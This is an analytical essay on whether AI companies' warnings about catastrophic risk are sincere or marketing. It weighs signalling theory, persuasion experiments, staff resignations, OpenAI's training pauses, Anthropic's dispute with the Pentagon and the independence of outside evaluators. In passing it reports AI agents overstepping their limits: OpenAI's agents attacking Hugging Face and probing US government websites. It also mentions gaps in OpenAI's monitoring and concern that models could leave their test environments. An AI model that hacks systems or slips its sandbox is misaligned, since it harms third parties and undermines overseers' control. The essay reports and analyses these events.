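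Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was "less than two" matched its best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out the company's doubt, which someone who had read only the public report could not have discovered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

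#### How independent they are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and because its people are too close to the company. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

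Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who has the law behind her. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, and METR can't stop a release. But he was writing in September, before METR published its findings about the early-warning threshold and the redactions. Neither finding helped Anthropic's image, and an evaluator that was only there to reassure the public would probably have left them out. The social ties could still affect which problems METR thinks to look for, and readers can't tell that from its published reports.

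Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though it got free use of the company's models. Transluce is taking nothing from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture therefore has a lot to lose by upsetting Anthropic, and its favourable findings deserve less weight than the same findings from an evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay.

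OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses the access needed for the tests most likely to embarrass it, a reassuring report will be much less credible.

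## The argument that warnings about AI are marketing

The essay in which Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic was mostly a warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and he called on developers to slow down.

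Sam Altman agreed the same day, 12 September. So did Elon Musk, who has Anthropic as a major data-centre customer, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

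Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public. An Associated Press analysis, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), suggested that what the companies had to gain from their warnings might be connected to those share sales and the coming US midterm elections. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

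### The argument in full

People usually make the case against such warnings in a sentence or a joke, which makes it hard to assess. Its strongest version runs as follows:

1. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. That impression brings the company customers, investors or favourable rules.
3. AI companies give warnings for that reason.
4. So the warnings deserve little belief.

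Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) write in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that alarm about AI "functions as sophisticated marketing hype". They reason that anyone who says a technology could destroy civilisation is also saying that it is powerful, and therefore commercially valuable.

This argument can hold even if nobody is lying. A chief executive could believe every word of a warning and still publish it mainly because it will benefit the company.

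Critics often treat three versions of the argument as one, though they differ in whom the warning is meant to influence. In the selling version, the warning impresses customers and investors. In the regulation version, it persuades lawmakers to write rules that suit the company. In the diversion version, it draws press and public attention away from harms AI is already causing. Evidence for one version can count against another, because a warning that frightens customers away hurts sales but may be very effective in getting a law passed.

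### What its proponents say

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument that warnings help sell AI. Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that companies that have taken in so much investment need to sell something extraordinary, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He says buyers will assume that such a powerful technology can also manage their email. He accepts that the risks can be real, but says the warnings are part of the pitch "intentional or not".

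In *Dear AI Companies*, Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He says that a company that believes its own warnings must stop building AI at once and try to stop everyone else, and that a company that doesn't believe them is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

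This leaves out Amodei's stated position that stopping alone would hand the field to less careful developers. That belief is very convenient for someone who runs an AI company, but he could still hold it sincerely. Newport's comparison with Ford also undercuts the idea that warnings are good marketing, since such warnings would reduce Ford's truck sales. As a remedy, he proposes that AI companies affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage, but this would replace the warnings with bare safety assurances, which are no easier to believe.

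Altman accused Amodei of "fear-based marketing" before endorsing Amodei's warning in September. He has either come to think that such warnings are justified or started using them as marketing himself.

The version of this argument about regulation has supporters on the left and right. Berkowitz reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power with Anthropic. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) describes Anthropic's share sale as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules.

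David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, attributes the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he also suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off that month's alarm, was "orchestrated". His best argument, reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), is that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission.

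One version of the argument is that the warnings divert attention from present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies flood the debate with future dangers, which make present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He contrasts them with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly told the Associated Press that talk of extinction pushes aside risks that exist today, and that militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

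### Whether warnings sell AI

Admitting a fault can help sell a product. In *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006), Martin Eisend combined the results of many experiments on advertisements that mention a drawback as well as benefits. On average, these advertisements made the advertiser seem more credible and the product somewhat more attractive, though the effect depended on how much negative information they contained and how important it was. A hotel that admits its rooms are small may gain more from seeming honest than it loses by mentioning the rooms. The possibility that a product might kill its customers is a far more serious drawback, so these findings may not apply to it.

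In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. Smokers who had seen the warning bought fewer cigarettes than those who hadn't when delivery was due the next day, but more when it was three months away. The researchers' explanation is that people think less about side effects when a product seems distant, but still trust the seller more for having mentioned them.

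This might help explain why warnings would appeal to investors, who are paying for profits that are years away, but it applies less well to customers who want to use a model now. It also doesn't support the idea that danger implies power, since the smokers presumably didn't take the risk of lung cancer as a sign that the cigarettes were good. In both lines of research, the warning helps because it makes the seller look honest, so if AI warnings work the same way, they promote the company's character.

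Anthropic has used danger in an advertisement. Its television commercial "There's hope in hard questions", which Landymore (2026) described in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, opened on a burning house. It then showed facial recognition scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street, and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Companies don't usually pay to broadcast things they expect to hurt them, so the commercial is good evidence that Anthropic thought treating danger frankly would help its reputation. It is less clear that the commercial did help, and Altman said he had taken it for satire.

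Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that this approach backfires with the general public. By the 1930s, airlines had an unwritten rule against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Gioino thinks that by constantly associating itself with safety, Anthropic implies the whole industry is unsafe. The comparison isn't perfect, because an AI model seems more powerful if it might break into a bank, while the risk of a crash doesn't make a plane seem more powerful. But Gioino's article and Serazio's, which Fortune published within seven weeks of each other, can't both be right about the same audience.

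*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests that warning of extinction is a poor way to get ordinary people's attention. In an experiment, 1,063 Americans compared 18 political messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, and it came fourth even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it more than most groups did.

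Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want the public to demand action on AI, including on its most extreme risks, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they were looking for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and a message could fail at that and still make AI seem impressive enough to buy. The method also gives only relative scores, so it can't show whether the extinction messages had no effect or just a smaller effect than the others. The direct test would be to offer people a subscription to a model, tell a random half of them that its maker considers it dangerous, and compare how many in each half subscribe.

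Fear doesn't appear to have made AI popular. Only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News survey cited in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. Axios nevertheless calls talk of danger an effective fundraising message, and notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026. That sum is weak evidence that such talk attracts investors, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast.

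The companies' behaviour in 2024 is evidence against the argument that their warnings are marketing. In September, shortly before OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round, Altman published an essay about the coming "Intelligence Age" that didn't mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI in October, and Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic the next month. If both men had thought that warnings of catastrophe attract investors, it would have been odd to publish optimistic essays so close to these investments.

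Corporate customers may be the most receptive audience. Amodei has told Fortune that putting safety first reassures them that Anthropic's models are less risky than its competitors'. This is plausible, although he has an interest in saying so. But the claim that reassures these customers is that Claude is safe. A warning that a model could take over the internet would probably put off a bank choosing one for customer service.

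### Whether warnings win favourable rules

The case that warnings help companies shape regulation is stronger. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sarah Heck's requests included blocking the sale of advanced chips to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are based.

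The warnings have also had some effect. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November the White House had issued an accord on "super intelligence" that encouraged other developers to take steps similar to those Anthropic had taken with its evaluators. In the same essay he proposes a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

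Companies have also asked for regulation in public while resisting it in private. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Altman was touring the world at the time, saying that AI needed rules.

But a company that frightens governments can't control what they do next. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted the US government's block on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The state's later law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on the developers with the most revenue. That is nearly the opposite of what Anthropic and OpenAI would have wanted if they were hoping that fear would produce rules that crush small competitors.

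It is also hard to see why Altman and Musk would support a scheme designed to keep Anthropic ahead. Karpf himself says that Anthropic was winning the race, and a slowdown normally favours the leader. Altman and Musk may have expected it to protect all the established companies from newcomers, or they may have been worried about AI. Musk had an extra reason to support it, since Anthropic is his customer.

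Sacks is right that any company can slow down by itself, but it would lose ground to the others. If several companies agreed to slow down together, they could break competition law. Amodei says some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and will need government support. It is fair to ask a company what it would do alone, but wanting a rule that also binds its competitors doesn't show that it is bluffing.

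### Whether warnings divert attention from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that warnings about existential risk divert attention from immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

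In the first and third experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms.

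One result fit the diversion version. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment showed no such drop, so the result was most likely due to chance.

These results count strongly against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about everything else. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey participant can rate every risk highly, but a committee has limited time, and work on extinction may leave none for biased hiring software. Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also very different from seeing three years of coverage, and a survey of the public can't show whom senators invite to testify. To measure whether the warnings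 divert legislators, researchers would need to compare hearings, bills and budgets before and after the warnings became prominent, preferably using a legislature where they never did as a control.

Kayser-Bril cites the European Commission as evidence. He says that a 2021 Commission document didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that by September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating a statement about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. He adds that she later pushed to weaken the AI Act.

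This shows that she had started talking about extinction, but not that she talked less about other things as a result. The final Act, adopted in 2024, was stricter than the first draft on at least one present harm, since it prohibited emotion detection at work. The Commission made its main proposal to soften the Act in November 2025, more than two years after her speech, and justified it as a way to simplify rules and help European companies compete. In California, legislators passed SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots in 2025. In October 2026, a month after the companies' appeals, eight states sued OpenAI over harms to its users. Politicians clearly didn't forget about present harms, though perhaps they would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction.

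Kayser-Bril also points to a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause on training more powerful models, which none of the executives who signed it observed. Musk, for example, had registered his own AI company that same month. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who would have had the most to gain from a diversion, didn't sign. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time.

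The warnings and the criticism of them also cover some of the same topics. Shoker told the Associated Press that talk of unproven threats distracts from problems such as uncontrolled hacking by AI systems. In his essay, Amodei cites such an incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as one of his two main reasons for slowing down.

### Whether companies warn because it pays

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all three versions of the argument "clearly false", partly because the worry is older than the companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that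 people should eventually expect machines to take control.

Many scientists with no AI company to promote also worry that AI is dangerous. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to fill in the survey, but that bias would have to be large to account for the result. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers, have also campaigned on the danger since 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but this is not quite right for Hinton, who worked at Google until he left to speak out.

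Luccioni and LaCroix say that the main people promoting fear of catastrophe are the executives, chief scientists and investors of the frontier developers. This claim is hard to reconcile with their own introduction, which mentions warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures.

The heads of several large technology companies have also played down fears about AI, passing up this supposed marketing trick. Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The same year Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg once called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. All three were selling AI or the chips it runs on, and if warnings of doom reliably increased sales, it is strange that none of them tried it. The trick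 may only work for a company that has built its brand on caution, as Volvo gained more from talking about car crashes than its competitors would have.

The companies didn't invent the worry about AI, and at least some of their leaders held it before it could have made them any money. But this doesn't answer the subtler objection that a sincere belief can spread because it is profitable, even if nobody adopts it for that reason.

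Suppose that in 2015 a hundred talented people were worried about AI. Some concluded that nobody should build it, and others that careful people should build it first. Only the second group founded companies, and the companies whose founders' worry appealed to recruits and investors grew fastest. Ten years later, the most prominent people in the industry would all sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that their own company should build it.

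Amodei describes something like this himself. In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. He calls these "market-like forces" and wants them to push other companies to behave better. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. If he is right, a reputation for taking danger seriously both costs the company money and earns it money, and an outsider can't easily tell which effect is larger.

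This kind of selection should make people more suspicious of some parts of a warning than others. Many people who would gain nothing from AI agree that it is dangerous, but far fewer of them agree that the best response is for Anthropic to stay at the frontier, which is the part no frontier developer could survive without believing.

The timing of warnings also deserves suspicion. Altman didn't mention extinction in his September 2024 essay, but two years later he was warning about it. He may have changed his message because it was convenient, but he may also have been responding to events, since by then his company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face.

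### From motive to disbelief

Even if companies warn about AI only because it pays, that doesn't prove the danger is small. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse stands to profit from the repair, so she should check the roof rather than take his word for it or dismiss the warning.

Likelihood ratios show how much the motive matters. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and that its maker would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 1.5, so a warning should raise their estimate to about 14%. If they then learn that the company issues the same warning with every release, the ratio falls to one and their estimate should return to 10%, but no lower.

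The argument is a reason to doubt claims that rest only on a company's word, but not claims supported by independent evidence. Outsiders have investigated Amodei's claim that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and mentioning it only to embarrass a competitor wouldn't affect whether it is true. His forecast of what a swarm could do in 6 to 12 months depends much more on his own judgment, so his interests matter more in judging it.

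The severity of the danger also matters. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Taken alone, this principle would favor whoever made up the most frightening story, so there must still be some reason to think the danger is real. But it does mean that a company's self-interest is a much better reason to dismiss its claim about a chatbot's writing style than its claim about a pandemic.

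Anyone who dismisses warnings about AI because of the speaker's motive also has to dismiss much of the reassurance. Nvidia profits when customers and governments feel relaxed about AI, Yann LeCun runs an AI company, and Sacks is a venture capitalist who advises a president opposed to strict regulation, but these interests don't show that they are wrong.

One can consistently accept a company's warning and reject what it asks for. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he is saying, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He wants the government to enforce the rules and make companies liable for the harm their products do, so that less depends on whether Amodei is sincere.

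## What makes a warning credible

Outsiders can't know for sure what an executive believes, but they can ask what the company gave up by issuing a warning, and whether a company that saw no danger would have said the same thing. They can also check the claims in the warning.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and carries no penalty if it is false. A chief executive's remark in an interview that AI could end civilisation is usually close to cheap talk. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar enough things.

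Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the company wants them 0.1 stricter, perhaps because rules would hurt its rivals more. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But suppose the regulator takes "low" to mean below 0.3 and "high" to mean above it, and sets the rules at the middle of the range the company names, either 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.2 wants rules of 0.3. It does best by admitting that the danger is low, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

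The company's "high" is therefore honest but vague, since it covers everything from 0.3 to 1. If the company wants even stricter rules, the range it will call "low" shrinks. Once it wants rules 0.25 stricter than the regulator does, it says "high" regardless of what it knows, so the regulator learns nothing.

A costly signal is an act that is worth doing only, or mainly, for someone who believes what it conveys. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) to explain why employers pay graduates more. If able people find a degree easier to get, having one is evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal depends on this difference in difficulty, so expense alone isn't enough. The money Anthropic spent on its television commercial about the dangers of AI is little evidence of what it believes, because a company that privately thought AI was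 harmless could have bought the same airtime at the same price and got the same publicity.

### How much difference cost makes

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on what the company loses by giving it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 companies have built something dangerous and know it. Someone who knows only this should put the chance that any given company has done so at 30%. If 90% of those 30 companies give a warning, that makes 27 true warnings. If warnings are easy to give and good for business, perhaps 80% of the other 70 companies give one too, which adds 56 false warnings. Only 27 of the 83 warnings are then true, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 30% to only about 33%.

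Now suppose that giving a warning hurts a company enough that only 20% of the 70 companies that see no danger give one. There are then 14 false warnings and still 27 true ones, so a warning should raise the listener's belief that the company sees danger to about 66%.

But cost can also silence companies that see a danger. If it cut the share of these companies that gave a warning from 90% to 45%, a warning would raise belief in the danger to only 49%. Silence would also be less reassuring, because the chance that a silent company had built something dangerous would be about 23%, compared with 5% if cost had deterred only false warnings. This is a reason to protect employees who report dangers, even though protection also makes false reports less risky.

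### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners seem to sense intuitively that a claim is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the courts by either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

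In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Some had learned that he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, so they expected him to oppose it. These students thought he was less biased and changed their minds more than students who had expected the speech.

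The researchers distinguished two worries a listener might have about a speaker. The speaker's background may have given him a one-sided view of the facts, or he may know the facts but be telling his audience what it wants to hear. Taking an unpopular position in front of a hostile crowd helps with the second worry but not much with the first.

These experiments show what persuades people, which isn't always what should. A speaker who knows that reluctance is convincing can pretend to be reluctant.

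A company's warning about its own AI is harder to classify than a criminal's call for stronger courts, because calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. This delayed OpenAI's work, but potential customers also learned from the warning that Astra might be one of the most capable models ever built. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it gained or lost overall.

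Readers can judge a warning better by separating its flattering parts from its unflattering ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. Because this admission doesn't help sell models, it deserves more trust than the company's account of how powerful Astra is, unless outsiders have tested Astra.

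### Six tests

The following questions can be put to any warning, whoever gives it:

- What did it cost the speaker, and would someone who didn't believe it have paid that?
- Does the speaker explain how the harm would happen?
- Does the warning include a forecast that could turn out to be wrong by some date?
- Can other people inspect the evidence?
- Do people with opposed interests agree with it?
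- Does the speaker behave as if it were true?

The questions about cost and behaviour mostly test whether the speaker is sincere, while those about the mechanism, the forecast and the evidence test whether the warning is accurate. Agreement between opponents can help with both, but only if they have something to lose by agreeing. Sam Altman's support for Dario Amodei's call to slow down is weaker than it looks, because both sell frontier AI and a slowdown might suit them both. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents "is still the most severe event we've seen". This statement is more convincing because it embarrassed his company.

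Describing a mechanism makes a warning easier to check but doesn't make it true. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one even though it is less likely, as every extra step also has to happen.

A sincere warning can be entirely wrong. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. His spending was strong evidence that he believed the prediction, which turned out to be false.

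The same problem affects the 100 companies. Suppose all of them are honest and warn whenever they see a danger, but they see one in only 90% of dangerous models and also in 30% of harmless ones. A warning should then raise a listener's belief that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 56%. Extra sacrifice by the companies would not raise it further, because nobody doubts their honesty; only better evidence would.

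### Resignations and personal estimates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times valued his stake at about $1.7 million, and he has said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists exposed the policy in May, OpenAI dropped it and he kept his equity.

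He kept the money in the end, but that doesn't weaken the signal, because he expected to lose it when he made the decision. Someone who was only posing as worried would hardly have risked most of his family's wealth. His willingness to do so shows that he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI very highly, but not that he was right when he told the Times there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. He could have made the same decision if he had thought the chance was 20%.

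His forecasts are better evidence of his judgment. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in 2021, he described each of the next five years and anticipated models that reason step by step and American export controls on AI chips. This record is a good reason to take his views on the pace of AI seriously. It is weaker evidence on whether AI will kill people, which he might judge badly even if he judges progress well.

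Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his thread on X had 169 million views within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

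Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The equity would have started vesting in early November, less than three weeks before the shares began trading, so he probably gave up a good deal of money, though he had been at the company for only four months. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he owned equity, but his thread criticised OpenAI too and accused many of its staff of not having "deeply internalized" what was at stake. On balance, his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, and it counts against David Sacks' suggestion that the whole thing was orchestrated.

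The thread does worse on the tests of accuracy. Coxon said that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, but he didn't explain how this would lead to everyone's death. He also reported that executives express more fear in private than in public. If so, their public warnings understate their fears, whereas a marketing campaign would exaggerate them. Readers have to take his word for what executives say in private, although it helps that, according to paddo, former colleagues who could have contradicted him called the thread "broadly accurate".

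Coxon was careful not to exaggerate. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks were low and that the danger lay in a future without proper safeguards, two qualifications that headlines mostly left out.

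Saying this probably did Hubinger little harm. He kept his job, and Amodei soon said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The most credible part of Hubinger's statement is his claim that Anthropic had no plan. It is unflattering to the company, he was in a position to know, and the company could have contradicted him. The 10% figure is much weaker evidence. It is useful as a rough measure of how worried a well-informed person is, but he might have said 5% or 20% on another day.

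In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings as criti-hype. He says that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence, and that Hubinger relied on the idea of recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, without evidence for it. He also complains that journalists repeated the round numbers without asking where they came from.

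Jones is right about the journalists and about how little Coxon explained. But there is some evidence that AI is helping to build better AI. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of roughly two, which is substantial but far short of runaway self-improvement. Jones himself regards rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure as a serious risk, so his disagreement with Hubinger is smaller than his tone suggests.

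### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in three months. The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, that its largest planned run was still on hold, and that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays". It announced the second halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Condon reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

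Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that the second pause lasted 11 days and that training restarted on 1 October. If so, the pause began several days before OpenAI announced it. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, when the company said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

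Stopping expensive work for weeks is a better signal than publishing an essay. However, OpenAI hasn't published what the pauses cost, and it decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It also benefited somewhat from the pauses, since a spokesperson cited the latest one when the Associated Press asked what the company had to gain from its warnings.

The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI thought its models could get out of their test environments, but weak evidence of how likely it thinks human extinction is. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has ordinary reasons to stop and fix its security, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk that the next victim will be a government. Executives who thought talk of extinction was silly might have done the same.

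The computing power OpenAI devotes to monitoring is less dramatic evidence, but it may be more convincing in the long run. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. If it still devotes that much in two years, when nobody is writing about Hugging Face, it will be hard to call the monitoring a publicity exercise. An outsider would need access to confirm this, so it is one thing the embedded evaluators could check.

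### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

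In response, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August one judge found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan reports. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

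Anthropic's refusal is probably the clearest costly act by any frontier developer. The contract was worth about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue, and Anthropic also risked its business with every other agency and with defence contractors. It did gain customers when Claude rose to the top of the app charts, but it could hardly have counted on that when it refused. Eight months later, it was still telling investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled.

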